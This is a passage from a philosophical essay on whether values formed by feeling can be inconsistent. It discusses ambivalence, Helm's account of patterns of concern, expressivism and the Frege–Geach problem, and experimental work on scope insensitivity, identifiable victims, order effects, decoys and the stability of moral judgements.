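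Greenspan thinks Patricia need not be irrational in having both feelings. As Razinsky explains Greenspan's argument, the appropriateness of emotions follows a different logic from the truth of statements. If a statement is true, its denial is false, but an emotion and its opposite can both be appropriate. Wringe adds that having both feelings may be better than having only one, because without disappointment Patricia would be overlooking her own claim to the post, and without happiness she would be overlooking Ian's.

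According to Wringe, Tappolet answers that the two emotions concern different aspects of the promotion. It is bad that the department won't flourish under Patricia's leadership, and good that Ian's hard work has paid off. Both can be true, so even a judgementalist can accept them together. Wringe objects that this makes it hard to see why ambivalence feels like a conflict. He compares the experience to an unresolved discord in music, which seems to need resolution even when it is pleasant to hear.

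Wringe's own explanation comes from the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who held that an emotion involves two judgements, one that something good or bad is present and one that a certain response to it is appropriate. Patricia judges that losing the post is bad and that "contraction" is appropriate, but also that Ian's success is good and that "expansion" is appropriate. Wringe suggests reading these terms as ways of expressing emotion in action, such as weeping and cheering. The judgements about good and bad are compatible, but those about how to respond are in tension. If they are unqualified judgements about how to respond overall, Patricia is somewhat irrational after all. But they need not be unqualified, since she can toast Ian's success at the party and be miserable when she gets home.

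Some mixed feelings don't divide into two. Cairns and Campeggiani (2025), in *Mixed Feelings*, describe the bittersweet experience of enjoying a heart-rending novel as one state that blends pleasant and unpleasant sides. Tappolet's division into aspects doesn't fit such a state well, but since the state is a single feeling, it isn't a case of two feelings contradicting each other.

Another of Wringe's examples is harder to resolve. Ximene is in love with Rodrigo, who accidentally kills her father, and she comes to hate him while still loving him. Her love and hatred may concern different things about him, and both may be appropriate. Greenspan's point about appropriateness shows that she can have both feelings without contradicting herself, but she still has to decide whether to marry him, and Greenspan's point doesn't settle that.

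### Patterns of concern

Helm rejects the idea, common to Hume and much of the later debate, that an emotion can be understood by itself. His example is a father who cares about having a clean house and gets angry when his children track mud into it. The children are the *target* of his anger, and in being angry he evaluates them as having offended him. Helm calls the clean house the *focus*, because the father's concern for it makes sense of the offence. His anger is warranted only if the clean house matters to him and the children harmed it, on purpose or through carelessness.

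Helm argues that the father's anger commits him to other emotions with the same focus. He ought to worry about whether he can clean up before his dinner guests arrive, and feel relieved if he does and embarrassed if he doesn't. It would seem inconsistent for him also to be upset with the children for tidying away their toys without being asked. He can occasionally fail to feel one of these emotions, but if he never noticed the dirt, it would make no sense to say that he cared about a clean house. Helm goes further and claims that caring about something just *is* having a rational pattern of emotions and desires focused on it, which also includes judgements about its worth if the creature can make them.

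This account may seem circular, because the clean house has to matter before the anger is warranted, but the anger is part of what makes it matter. Helm accepts the circle but denies that it is vicious, because neither the emotions nor the mattering comes first and each makes sense only as part of the whole pattern. This is plausible for concerns that develop gradually, but it is then hard to say whether a person's first anger about something was warranted.

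Helm's theory explains well why neither of Patricia's feelings is a mistake. She cares about her career and about Ian, so she has two patterns with different focuses, and each calls for its own response to the news. If she had felt no disappointment at all, that would be some evidence that she had never much wanted the post.

By contrast, the frightened passenger's dread before take-off, fear during turbulence and relief on landing fit together very well, and all have her life as their focus. But they fail Helm's other condition of warrant, because the plane doesn't threaten her life in the way she fears. So a person's feelings can support one another and still be wrong about the world. Helm doesn't assume, though, that judgement is always right when it conflicts with feeling. If someone walking down an unfamiliar street at night keeps telling himself that he is perfectly safe, his continuing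 fear may show that this is wishful thinking.

Helm's theory clearly explains how feelings can be inconsistent, but it concerns what a person *ought* to feel, given what she cares about, and does not establish that most people's feelings are consistent. It also depends on identifying the focus correctly. If the donor who helps the child in the photograph cares about children's welfare, she ought to be moved by the thousands as well. If she cares only about this girl, her indifference to the others breaks no commitment. Her sympathy for the girl is compatible with both possibilities, so one would have to see how she feels about other children to tell which is true.

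Separate concerns may also conflict. The father might love a clean house and also love having his children run in and out of the garden. Each pattern of feelings could be complete while he has no idea which should give way. In *Emotional Reason* (2001), Helm discusses people whose feelings and judgements have split into rival perspectives in this way. According to Metapsychology's review of the book, Helm thinks they may have to change the pattern of their feelings slowly, because a new judgement alone won't normally change it.

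### Expressivism and the Frege–Geach problem

Hume's account of passions also makes it hard to explain how people can contradict each other when they put their feelings into words. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* outlines his argument that moral distinctions don't come from reason alone, because they influence action and reason alone cannot. Expressivists such as Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard develop this into a theory of moral language, in which someone who says that stealing is wrong is expressing an attitude against stealing rather than describing a fact. But "stealing is wrong" contradicts "stealing is not wrong". If these sentences express attitudes, then it must be possible for attitudes to be inconsistent, even if they represent nothing.

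Plans can be inconsistent even though they are neither true nor false. A person who plans to be in Paris at noon on Friday and also plans to be in London at that time has inconsistent plans. Gibbard applies this to moral judgements, which he treats as something like plans for what to do or feel. Two such judgements are inconsistent if no complete plan could include both.

In the 1960s the philosopher Peter Geach, building on a point made by Gottlob Frege, argued that expressivists cannot explain ordinary moral reasoning. Consider this inference:

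1. Tormenting the cat is wrong.
2. If tormenting the cat is wrong, then getting your little brother to torment the cat is wrong.
3. So getting your little brother to torment the cat is wrong.

Anyone who accepts lines 1 and 2 but rejects line 3 contradicts herself. A person who asserts line 1 expresses disapproval of tormenting the cat. But someone can assert line 2 without disapproving of tormenting the cat, just as someone can say "if it is raining, the match is off" without believing it is raining. The words "tormenting the cat is wrong" therefore can't express disapproval in line 2. If they express disapproval in line 1 and mean something else in line 2, the inference fails, like an argument that uses "bank" for a river bank in one line and a place to keep money in the next.

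Blackburn replied in *Spreading the Word* (1984) that line 2 expresses an attitude towards a combination of attitudes. Someone who asserts it disapproves of being against tormenting the cat but not against getting one's brother to do it. If she accepts lines 1 and 2 but not line 3, she has the combination she disapproves of. Crispin Wright and others objected that she may be a hypocrite but isn't being illogical. People often disapprove of their own attitudes without making an error in logic, as when a smoker disapproves of her liking for cigarettes.

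Gibbard's version comes closer to a real contradiction. He considers every complete plan a person could have, meaning a plan that, for each act, either forbids or permits it. Line 1 rules out the plans that permit tormenting the cat. Line 2 rules out those that forbid tormenting the cat but permit getting one's brother to do it. All the remaining plans forbid getting one's brother to do it, so someone who accepts lines 1 and 2 but rejects line 3 has no complete plan left.

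Critics reply that this assumes what expressivists need to explain. Thinking that stealing is *not* wrong takes more than not disapproving of it, since a baby doesn't disapprove of it either. It seems to require a second attitude, such as tolerance, and expressivists must then explain why tolerating an act is inconsistent with disapproving of it. Gibbard builds this inconsistency into his account by stipulating that no plan both forbids and permits the same act.

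Even if expressivists can solve this problem, plans would be a poor model for most feelings. Someone who plans to go out tonight and also plans to stay in has to give up one plan, but someone who would like to go out and would also like to stay in has nothing to correct. Patricia's happiness and disappointment are more like these desires. Values are somewhere in between, and they are more like plans when they guide choices, because someone cannot put her career before her friends and her friends before her career in the same decision. Two compatible feelings may therefore conflict once they become lasting priorities.

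### What remains of the first premise

The first premise could be a claim about how a feeling arises or about what it contains. A reader can pity one child without having thought about any other, and that pity can still commit the reader to some response to other children. The premise is plausible as a claim about how feelings arise, but as a claim about what they contain, it is true only on some of these theories.

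Hume accepts the premise in both senses, but this helps the argument less than it seems to. If passions cannot contradict one another, the conflicts in the second premise can only be conflicts in what people do, and there is no contradiction for reasoning to remove. On the judgementalist view, the premise is false of what feelings contain, because a judgement about one case can contradict a judgement about another whether or not the person notices. The perceptual theory keeps the premise without threatening coherence, because if people perceive value accurately in each case, their feelings will fit together as well as the values themselves do. For Helm, the premise is false of feelings with the same focus, and he leaves more room for conflict between different concerns.

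Helm's account seems the most useful of these for lasting values, because it explains why someone who never worries about a thing, and is never relieved when it is safe, probably doesn't value it. One can accept this without accepting his stronger claim that the pattern of feelings makes the thing matter.

Hardly anyone forms values by feeling alone in the strictest sense. Except perhaps for reactions as fast as the jump at the snake, feelings come with beliefs or perceptions. Mueller (2021) discusses the view that people must be aware of something's value before they respond to it with emotion, since they feel the emotion *for a reason*. Majeed takes a weaker claim from Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni, that emotions depend on information from other mental states. Grief may depend on a memory, and dread on something a person imagines. Even Hume's longing for the fruit depended on a belief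 about how it would taste.

People can still form values by feeling without any systematic reasoning, which is the more useful meaning of "feeling alone." Their beliefs then give them one way to correct their feelings without comparing principles. Helm repeats Solomon's example of a man who is angry at someone he believes stole his car. When he learns that the person didn't take it, his anger ought to disappear, and he doesn't need a theory of property for that to happen. The frightened passenger already has the relevant facts, but they haven't been enough to correct her fear.

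## Where judgements made by feeling conflict

According to the second premise, feelings about related cases will conflict. Patricia could be glad and disappointed about the same promotion without contradicting herself, so if the premise is true, the conflicts must show up in what people pay, choose or condemn. Psychologists have found many apparent conflicts of this kind, but in most of their experiments, participants only have to give a judgement and can reach it however they like. Feeling may cause the conflicts, but so could careless arithmetic or a confusing question.

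### Feeling and number

In *Music, pandas, and muggers*, Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004) tried to separate feeling from calculation. In the music study, which Schley, de Langhe and Long (2020) describe in *System 1 Is Not Scope Insensitive*, people said how much they would pay for either five or ten Madonna CDs. Beforehand, some had reported how they felt about emotionally charged topics, while others had solved a few numerical problems. The number of CDs affected the price less among those who had reported their feelings. In the panda study, people said how much they would give to save either one panda or four. The number mattered when the pandas were shown as plain dots, but hardly at all when they were shown in appealing pictures.

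Hsee and Rottenstreich conclude that people who rely on feeling notice whether there is anything there to value, but hardly notice how much of it there is. This is scope insensitivity. In its extreme form, the value v of saving n individuals is a step function:

v(0) = 0, and v(n) = k for every n of 1 or more

When people calculate, value comes closer to rising in proportion to n.

Suppose that a woman's sympathy moves her to give $20 whenever a group of people is in danger, whatever its size. On Monday a charity writes to ask her to help rescue 100 villagers from a flood, and she gives $20. On Tuesday it asks her to help 200 more on the other side of the river, and she gives another $20. If the charity had sent one letter about all 300 villagers, she would have given $20 instead of $40. The villagers and the danger are the same in both cases, but the size of her gift depends on how many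 letters the charity sends, so she fails the test of independence from irrelevant features. She could also contradict herself about a single offer. If rescuing all 300 cost $30, she would pay when the charity described it as two rescues at $15 each, but not when it described it as one.

A less extreme value function has the same problem if it flattens as the numbers grow. If she gave one dollar times the square root of the number in danger, the two letters would bring in $10 and about $14, and the single letter about $17. Only a value proportional to the number of people gives the same total however the appeal is divided.

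A flattening value function isn't incoherent by itself, however. Someone who already owns five Madonna CDs has less use for the next five, and can account for this by counting from what she already has. The donor could do the same. After helping the 100 villagers on Monday, she would value helping the other 200 at v(300) − v(100), which is zero on the step function. She would give $20 in total however the charity divided its appeal, and she would be consistent, though she would do nothing for the 200 people across the river. The conflict arises because she starts again from zero with every letter, which is roughly how feelings arise according to the first premise.

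However, this research doesn't show that any one person behaved like the donor. As Schley and colleagues point out, participants typically see only one of the two amounts, and researchers infer the shape of the value function by averaging over different people and assuming that an amount of zero has a value of zero. They list seven papers that found a similar pattern with other goods and methods. Those results make the pattern more likely to be general, but they don't replicate the original experiments.

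### Ranks and amounts

Schley and colleagues also dispute the explanation. Psychologists use "system 1" for fast, effortless processing, which often draws on emotion, and "system 2" for slower, more deliberate calculation. On the usual view, system 1 becomes less sensitive to quantity as amounts grow. Schley and colleagues asked 538 people online what they would pay for each of three pizzas. Everyone saw a 10-inch pizza and an 18-inch one, but the middle pizza was 12, 14 or 16 inches, depending on the group.

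The researchers put each person's answers on a scale where 0 was what that person would pay for the smallest pizza, at 10 inches, and 1 was what they would pay for the largest, at 18 inches. One group's middle pizza was 12 inches, a quarter of the way between the two, but people valued it at 0.37, which looks like the usual flattening. The other group's middle pizza was 16 inches, three-quarters of the way, but people valued it at only 0.59, so the last two inches added more than their share of the value. In both groups, the middle pizza's value had moved towards the halfway point. Measuring the pizzas by area, which puts the middle sizes at about 0.20 and 0.70, makes little difference to this pattern. When the pizzas also carried labels such as "small", "medium" and "large", the values moved closer still to halfway, to 0.41 and 0.52.

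An older theory of perception, called range–frequency theory, explains this well. It treats the judged size of something as a weighted average of its position between the smallest and largest things on view and its rank among them:

judged size = w × position + (1 − w) × rank

The middle of three pizzas always has a rank of 0.5, however close its size is to either of the others. On this reading, the pizza results give w a value of about 0.43 without labels and about 0.22 with them, so people paid more attention to which pizza was bigger than to how much bigger it was. Schley and colleagues found that time pressure and extra information to keep in mind made the distortion larger. It was smaller among people who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short maths problems with tempting wrong answers. The researchers conclude that fast processing compares amounts by rank, and that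 using the distances between them takes effort.

If they are right, fast judgement is sensitive to quantity but incoherent in another way, because how much people value a pizza depends on which other pizzas are on the menu. Again, an irrelevant feature affects the judgement. It is less clear that feeling is the cause, since time pressure doesn't necessarily make people emotional and few people feel strongly about the size of a pizza. The experiments also don't show what happens when someone reads a single charity letter and has no other amounts to rank, so Hsee and Rottenstreich's account could still be correct in that case.

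*Affective Boundaries of Scope Insensitivity* (Chang and Pham, 2018) gives better evidence that feeling plays some part. In seven experiments and two replications, people were less sensitive to quantity when deciding about things close to them, whether in time (past or future), socially or physically, than when deciding about more distant things. Chang and Pham propose that this is because feeling deals mainly with what is close to oneself. Their result does not fit easily with the donor who ignores thousands of hungry children on another continent, since distance should make her more sensitive to their number. Perhaps she ignores them for a different reason, such as thinking that three dollars would make no difference to a famine.

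### One victim and many

An experiment by Small and colleagues comes closest to isolating feeling among those on sympathy for a single victim. They gave 165 people on a university campus $5 each. Some people did sums, such as working out how far an object travels in 360 seconds, while others gave one word for what they felt on hearing words like "baby". Everyone then had a chance to donate to Save the Children after reading either about a little girl or statistics about hunger. Those who read about the girl gave $2.34 on average after the questions about feelings, compared with $1.19 after the sums. Among those who read the statistics, donations did not differ significantly between the two tasks.

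Every group did a task, so this experiment can't show whether the questions about feelings raised donations to the girl or the sums lowered them. But in two of their other experiments, people who had done neither task gave the girl at least as much as those who had answered the questions about feelings, which suggests that the sums lowered donations. If the effect is real, it is a clear failure of independence from irrelevant features, because a page of sums has no bearing on what a hungry child should receive.

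Small and Loewenstein had earlier found a difference in giving that is harder to defend than a response to a photograph. They asked people to donate to Habitat for Humanity to help build a house for a needy family. Some requests said the charity had already selected the family, and others said it would select one. No request identified the family, but people gave more when the charity had already selected it. Donors couldn't picture anyone in either case, so the wish to picture the person they were helping can't justify the difference.

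In another experiment by Small and colleagues, 99 people read one of two versions of the lesson on this research before the charity letter. Some read that people react more strongly to specific victims, and the others read that people react less strongly to statistics. The wording made no significant difference to their donations, although with so few participants an effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

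These findings now need considerable caution. In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (2024), Maier, Wong and Feldman failed to reproduce the difference between the girl's letter and the factual one, and they also reanalysed the wider literature. A 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley had combined 41 effects from 22 experiments and found a correlation of only .05 between identifying a victim and helping. In one study of 12,802 participants, the correlation was .004. Maier and colleagues found signs that studies with positive results had been more likely to be published, and after adjusting for this they estimated a correlation of .002. On their analysis, the data were about fifteen times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

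The identifiable victim effect is probably the best-known example of feeling leading people to value lives inconsistently, but it is no longer strong evidence of this. Giving a victim a name and a face seems to change donations much less than the early experiments suggested. This doesn't show that people value every life equally, since donors may still favour their own neighbours or forget about last year's famine.

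### Cases seen alone and side by side

Sunstein and his co-authors' argument about punishment depends on comparison, as a made-up example shows. Suppose harm is measured on a scale from 0 to 100. Unsafe workplaces do between 40 and 100 units of harm, and offences against wildlife do between 5 and 30. An official sets each fine according to where the offence falls within its own category, up to a maximum of $100,000. A workplace offence that does 55 units of harm is a quarter of the way up its category, so the fine is $25,000. A wildlife offence that does 30 units is the worst of its kind, so the fine is $100,000. The official has ranked the offences within each category correctly, but the less harmful offence carries four times the fine.

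Much as in the pizza experiment, people here judge something by where it falls among whatever else they have in mind, so their judgement changes when those other things change. Small and colleagues review research that found a similar pattern in how people respond to deaths in a disaster. Ten deaths in a community of 200 worry people much more than ten deaths in a population of many millions. This may be partly reasonable, since losing ten people could ruin a village as well as bereave ten families. But insofar as people care only about the lives lost, the size of the population shouldn't matter.

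Feeling isn't needed to explain the fines. An official who felt no outrage could produce the same pattern by grading each category on a curve, as a teacher might with two classes of different ability. Outrage may still matter if its strength depends on what people compare an offence with. In that case, the fines are inconsistent because the outrage is, but the inconsistency starts with the comparison.

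Putting cases side by side often changes people's judgements. Small and colleagues describe an experiment by Kogut and Ritov in which some people could give to one identified child, others to a group of identified children, and others to either or both. People who saw only one appeal gave more to the single child than to the group. People who saw both gave similar amounts to each, but fewer of them donated and they gave less on average. Small and colleagues found something comparable with 159 people. On average, those who read only about a girl gave $2.38, those who read only statistics gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43, although their money would still go to the girl.

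These results may not be robust either. A close replication of a related experiment by Kogut and Ritov, with 1,835 American participants, later found no effect of showing one child instead of eight, or of naming and picturing the children. If people who see only one appeal treat the child and the group alike, there is no inconsistency for seeing both appeals to remove.

When a judgement made side by side conflicts with one made in isolation, the isolated judgement may be closer to the person's real view. Hsee and Zhang (2004) point out in *Distinction Bias* that people often compare several options when they choose, but usually live with only one afterwards. Someone choosing between two televisions in a shop might pay extra for a slightly brighter picture and never notice the brightness at home, where she has nothing to compare it with. Her separate judgement of each television would have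 been a better guide to how much she would enjoy it.

Punishment is different because the fairness of a penalty depends partly on how it compares with other penalties. A person who pays $100,000 for the lesser harm has grounds for complaint even if no official looks at the two cases together. A judgement made by comparing cases side by side therefore deserves more trust when the relation between them matters in itself, as it does for fines, and perhaps less when only the experience of one option matters.

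### The order of cases

People's judgements of a case may also depend on what they have just judged. The best-known evidence uses trolley cases, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch case, someone can divert it onto another track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop it is to push a heavy person off a bridge into its path. *Order Effects in Moral Judgments* (Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel, 2011) reviews a study by Lanteri and colleagues in which 94 per cent of people accepted diverting the trolley when they judged that case first, but only 78 per cent did when they judged the footbridge case first. If the two groups were otherwise alike, reversing the order would have changed the answers of at least 16 people in every 100 about the switch case. The order made almost no difference to judgements about pushing, which 46 per cent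 accepted when they judged the footbridge case first and 48 per cent when they judged it second.

Wiegmann and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they reanalysed an experiment by Petrinovich and O'Neill. On a scale from −5 to +5, average agreement with diverting the trolley was 2.9 when people judged it first, but 1.5 when they had already considered saving five people by scanning a healthy person's brain, which would kill that person, or by removing the person's organs. The order hardly affected agreement with the other two acts. Wiegmann and colleagues propose that order affects judgements only of acts people would normally accept, and only when they have just judged an act they reject. Their own experiment, with several further cases between the footbridge and the switch, largely confirmed this.

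Their explanation is that people carry a negative verdict over to the next case if the two seem similar enough. Their judgement of the switch is then not independent of irrelevant features, because the switch kills and saves the same number of people whichever case comes first. But people may do this partly because they want to be coherent. Someone who has just said that it is wrong to push one person to save five may notice that the switch also kills one to save five, and become less willing to approve of using it. Her two judgements then support each other better than they would have in the other order, but improving the fit has made her judgement of the switch depend on which case she happened to consider first.

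A wish to be coherent doesn't explain the asymmetry, since people who have just approved of pulling the switch could also be coherent by approving of pushing, but they seldom do. Pushing someone off a bridge may arouse a stronger feeling than pulling a switch, and strong feelings may be harder to change. The figures above don't test this guess, because people reported only their judgements. They are evidence about unaided moral judgement, which may have involved both feeling and some quick reasoning about similar cases.

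### Options that nobody chooses

When different people see different sets of options, a difference in their choices doesn't have to mean that anyone is incoherent. Schley and colleagues offered 500 people small, medium and large coffees, and varied the medium from 14 to 18 ounces. Among people who chose either the small or the large, the share choosing the small rose from about 40 to about 70 per cent as the medium got larger. This could happen even if everyone had a fixed ranking. Some people who would pay for a large coffee rather than settle for 14 ounces would be happy with 18 ounces at the lower price, so they would choose the larger medium, leaving fewer buyers for the large.

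*Ethical choice reversals* (Hao and Lewis, 2024) avoids this problem by having the same people choose from both versions of a set. The method comes from research on gambling. One bet offers a 40 per cent chance of $25 and another a 30 per cent chance of $33, so the average winnings are almost equal, at $10 and $9.90. A third bet, the decoy, offers a 40 per cent chance of $22, which is plainly worse than the first. Few people want the decoy, but adding it makes the first bet more popular. A decoy that is plainly worse than the second bet makes the second more popular.

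Hao and Lewis first repeated the gambling experiment with 150 students. They then turned the bets into rescue plans after a natural disaster, with the same probabilities and values, and found almost the same pattern. Further experiments included scenarios in which some features had no numbers attached. The effect remained, but its size varied, partly because people disagreed about which features were better. A decoy is plainly worse than another option only for someone who ranks the features as expected.

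A decoy effect is a failure of independence from irrelevant features, since someone choosing between two rescue plans has no reason to care about a third that is worse than one of them. The number of reversals alone can be misleading, as the number of circular choices was. In the original study of gambles, people switched towards the bet that was better than the decoy in about 15 to 20 per cent of pairs. Someone who tossed a coin between the two main bets each time would do so in 25 per cent of pairs, and would switch the opposite way just as often. Better evidence for the effect is that people chose each option more often when the decoy was worse than that option, because coin tosses wouldn't produce such a consistent shift.

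Feeling is unlikely to be the main cause of these reversals. Hao and Lewis cite similar effects when people judge the sizes of shapes, and in the choices of monkeys and even slime moulds, which have no sympathy or disgust. They also cite earlier work that found such reversals in trolley-style cases regardless of people's expertise in philosophy. They suggest that a decision-maker with limited capacity might reverse its choices in this way even when it uses that capacity well. If so, the experiments support the claim that people's moral choices conflict, but not that feeling causes the conflicts.

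### The same dilemma a week later

All the failures so far depend on some change in how people encounter a question. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) tested whether people would judge the same dilemmas the same way twice. They gave 288 people six dilemmas in which an act would kill one person and save five, and asked them to rate each act from 1 (definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not). Six to eight days later, the same people answered again, with only the characters' names changed.

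Participants changed 49 per cent of their ratings the second time, and 14 per cent of all ratings crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. Ratings that crossed it moved by about three and a half points on average. Of the participants, 54 per cent reversed at least one of their six judgements, so the reversals did not come from just a few careless people. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was .66, the same as in an earlier study by Helzer and colleagues.

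Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that their correlation for these dilemmas was not unusual compared with those for other questionnaires about morality, which ranged from .44 to .82 in the studies they reviewed. They checked because dilemmas of this kind set one moral concern against another, which might make people's judgements unusually unsteady.

Changing an answer isn't a fault if the person has thought of a good reason for it. To find out how often this happened, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked the participants back for a third round, and 241 gave usable answers. Someone who had changed a rating between the first two rounds had about three times the odds of changing it again, whereas views changed for reasons should mostly have lasted. Only 16 per cent of participants said that thinking about a dilemma or discussing it had changed their mind, and they accounted for about a sixth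 of the changes. People who scored higher on a measure of open-minded thinking were no more likely to change their ratings.

These results look more like noise than a lasting conflict between values. If everyone had a settled view of each dilemma but, at random, answered on the wrong side of the midpoint with probability e, they would change sides between two rounds with probability 2e(1 − e). This comes to 14 per cent when e is about 0.076, so a slip one time in thirteen would be enough to produce the reversals. Slips are probably less evenly spread than this, since the repeated changes suggest that some people are close to undecided about a particular dilemma and slip often, while others hardly slip. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also mention measurement error as a possible explanation. People might take less care over an online questionnaire than over a real decision, and be steadier in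 life than in the study.

The study doesn't isolate feeling, because participants could reach their ratings in any way they liked, but the differences among the dilemmas are suggestive. Only 8 per cent of ratings crossed the midpoint in the Transplant dilemma, compared with 20 per cent in Gas, the least stable dilemma. Most people find killing a healthy person for their organs repugnant, and strong revulsion may keep a judgement stable from one week to the next. However, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did not measure revulsion, and when people did reverse their view of Transplant, they moved further along the scale than in any other dilemma.

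## Evidence that feeling keeps choices consistent

People's steady answers to the Transplant dilemma suggest that feeling may sometimes make judgements more consistent, a possibility the second premise ignores. Many people would expect the opposite. Lee, Amir and Ariely (*In Search of Homo Economicus*, 2009) asked 16 doctoral students in economics or psychology how rational they considered various behaviours, such as long-term planning and acting on impulse. Another 16 students rated how strongly they associated the same behaviours with thinking or emotion. The two sets of ratings correlated at .95, so the students treated "emotional" as nearly synonymous with "irrational".

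### Choosing between gadgets

Lee and colleagues tested this assumption in five experiments. Participants first studied the names, pictures and descriptions of eight or ten gadgets, including a voice-recording key chain and a pen with a built-in radio. They then chose between the two gadgets in every possible pair, 28 pairs for eight gadgets or 45 for ten. The researchers counted how often a person's choices formed a circle, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A.

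Five experiments were designed to vary how much people relied on feeling. In the first two, some people saw pictures of the gadgets while choosing and others saw only the names, because earlier research had found that pictures arouse more feeling than words. The third compared colour pictures with black-and-white ones. In the fourth, people first described either two or ten occasions when they had trusted their feelings and been right. Ten are hard to think of, so people who try tend to conclude that their feelings are seldom reliable. In the fifth, people had to remember a code of three or ten digits while they chose, on the theory that people rely more on feeling when their minds are busy.

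In every experiment, the group that was expected to rely more on feeling made fewer circular choices. The last column divides each difference by the typical spread among participants.

| How the groups differed | People compared | Average circles, more feeling | Average circles, less feeling | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures or names, online | 534 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 0.35 |
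| Pictures or names, in a laboratory | 50 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.72 |
| Colour or black-and-white pictures | 88 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 0.44 |
| High or low trust in feelings | 202 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 0.29 |
| Ten digits or three to remember | 40 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0.65 |

By the usual conventions, these differences are small to moderate, and every group was fairly consistent. Choosing by coin toss would produce an average of 14 circles with eight gadgets and 30 with ten. If every choice has the same small chance of departing from a fixed ranking, the averages in the first experiment correspond to about one departure in 45 choices for people who saw pictures and about two in 45 for people who saw names.

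Lee and colleagues also tested whether pictures might simply help people remember what they chose before. In the laboratory, they showed a third group both names and pictures, which should have made remembering easiest. That group made 1.2 circles on average, about as many as the people who saw only names. The researchers conclude that reading a name prompts people to analyse, which adds noise to their choices.

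Lee and colleagues' account of the digits is less convincing. People with a ten-digit code in mind may have used a simple rule, such as always taking the more useful gadget, which would produce no circular choices whatever they felt. Lee and colleagues reply that simple rules can also produce circular choices, and that the two groups ranked the gadgets in much the same order. The second reply is somewhat persuasive, because people who switched to a rule would probably have ended up with different favourites. But with only 40 participants, a change of favourites would have been hard to detect.

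Lee and colleagues also pooled the choices of all 939 participants and found that gadgets that other students had rated more exciting than useful appeared in fewer circles. This may have little to do with feeling. The exciting gadgets may just have been the favourites, and a gadget that someone likes much more than the rest seldom ends up in a circle.

As the researchers say, the experiments measure noise, not lasting circular preferences. They also concern quick reactions of liking and disliking, and Lee and colleagues warn against extending the results to strong emotions. The choices, such as between a key chain and a pen, had no moral stakes and didn't require weighing one person's needs against another's. A donor whose sympathy was reliably unaffected by the number of people in need could also go through all 45 pairs without showing any circular preferences.

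### Two more seconds of thought

Nordgren and Dijksterhuis (2009), in *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, tested stability instead of transitivity. In their first experiment, 32 students rated the attractiveness of Chinese characters, then did so again about 50 minutes later. Half were told to think hard about each character and find clear reasons for liking or disliking it, and the other half were told to go by their first impression. On a 50-point scale, ratings changed by an average of 7.85 points among those who looked for reasons and 5.83 among those who went by first impressions (p = .05).

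The same thing happened when 73 students rated paintings, half from the Museum of Modern Art in New York and half from the Museum of Bad Art in Boston. Ratings changed by 3.82 points among students who deliberated and 3.09 among those who didn't, and deliberating didn't make students better at telling the two museums' paintings apart. In a third experiment, 60 students rated jellybeans after tasting them. Their ratings changed by 4.72 points if they were told to deliberate, 3.19 if they were told to go by first impressions and 3.44 if they had no instructions. Deliberating made students less consistent than they were without instructions, and being told to go by first impressions made little difference.

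In the first experiment, students who deliberated spent 4.6 seconds on each character in the first session, and the other students spent 2.4. Two extra seconds may be enough to notice a feature and find a word for it, but not to compare cases and principles. The students also judged one item at a time, and nobody asked them to make their ratings consistent. These results are therefore evidence about hasty reason-giving, but only weak evidence about systematic reasoning.

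Nordgren and Dijksterhuis compare deliberation to a spotlight, which picks out features that are easy to describe and leaves the rest in the dark. If it picks out different features on different occasions, the person's ratings will change. They cite an experiment by Levine, Halberstadt and Goldstone in which people rated faces. Those who first thought about their reasons gave the same feature more weight in some faces than in others.

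If this explanation is right, deliberation should do little harm when there is little to weigh. In the fourth experiment, 90 students rated imaginary apartments. When the descriptions listed nine features, ratings moved by 6.60 points with deliberation and 5.18 without. When they listed only location, price and size, the figures were 4.54 and 4.91, which is no real difference. But the evidence that the number of features mattered was borderline (p = .06).

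The last experiment suggests that people may be consistent when they have one thing to go on, which need not be a feeling. All 93 students deliberated about Chinese characters, but some had to consider only symmetry, others had to consider five features, and the rest could deliberate as they liked. Their ratings moved by 5.61, 7.25 and 6.83 points respectively. Students who considered only symmetry were about as consistent as those in the first experiment who had gone by first impressions, though the comparison is rough because these were different groups of students. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis point out that someone who judged apartments solely by the number of electrical sockets in the kitchen would reach the same verdict every time.

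Other research suggests that giving reasons can also make judgements worse. In Wilson and Schooler's jam study (1991), as Nordgren and Dijksterhuis report, people who analysed their reasons agreed less with experts. Wilson and other colleagues later let people choose an art poster to take home, and those who had listed their reasons were less satisfied with their poster a few weeks afterwards.

Dijksterhuis went further and argued that people make complex decisions best without conscious thought. In an experiment that Lee and colleagues describe, people who thought carefully for four minutes before choosing a car chose worse than people who spent the time on anagrams. Other researchers have struggled to repeat this result. Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, tested 399 people and found no advantage for the distracted group. They also reviewed earlier experiments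 and found that the positive results came from small samples. This work doesn't directly test whether deliberation makes people inconsistent, but the experiments on characters and jellybeans belong to the same line of research and also had small samples.

The ten experiments on gadgets and ratings also call for caution because most of their main comparisons have p values between .02 and .05. A result that only just reaches .05 has about an even chance of reaching it again in a repeat of the same size, even if the true effect is as large as the first estimate. So many narrowly significant results suggest that some less successful experiments or analyses went unreported. The difference between pictures and names was much clearer in both online experiments that tested it, so it is probably real, but it is less certain that feeling explains it.

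### Order in moral choices

When researchers allow for noise, people's preferences often prove more orderly than their individual answers suggest. Regenwetter and Dana show that data from many experiments designed to produce intransitive choices are consistent with transitive preferences.

The same seems to be true of moral choices. The 28 people in *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* satisfied both the weak utility model and the random utility model. A third model, in which Regenwetter and colleagues allowed only a low rate of departures from a single ranking, fitted poorly. The data favoured the random utility model, so the participants resembled the donor whose ranking changed with her mood, except that their changing rankings didn't combine into a circular one.

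Even coin tosses would satisfy both models, so choices can pass these tests and still be quite disordered. The results are evidence against widespread structural conflict in moral choice, but they don't show that people have firm views.

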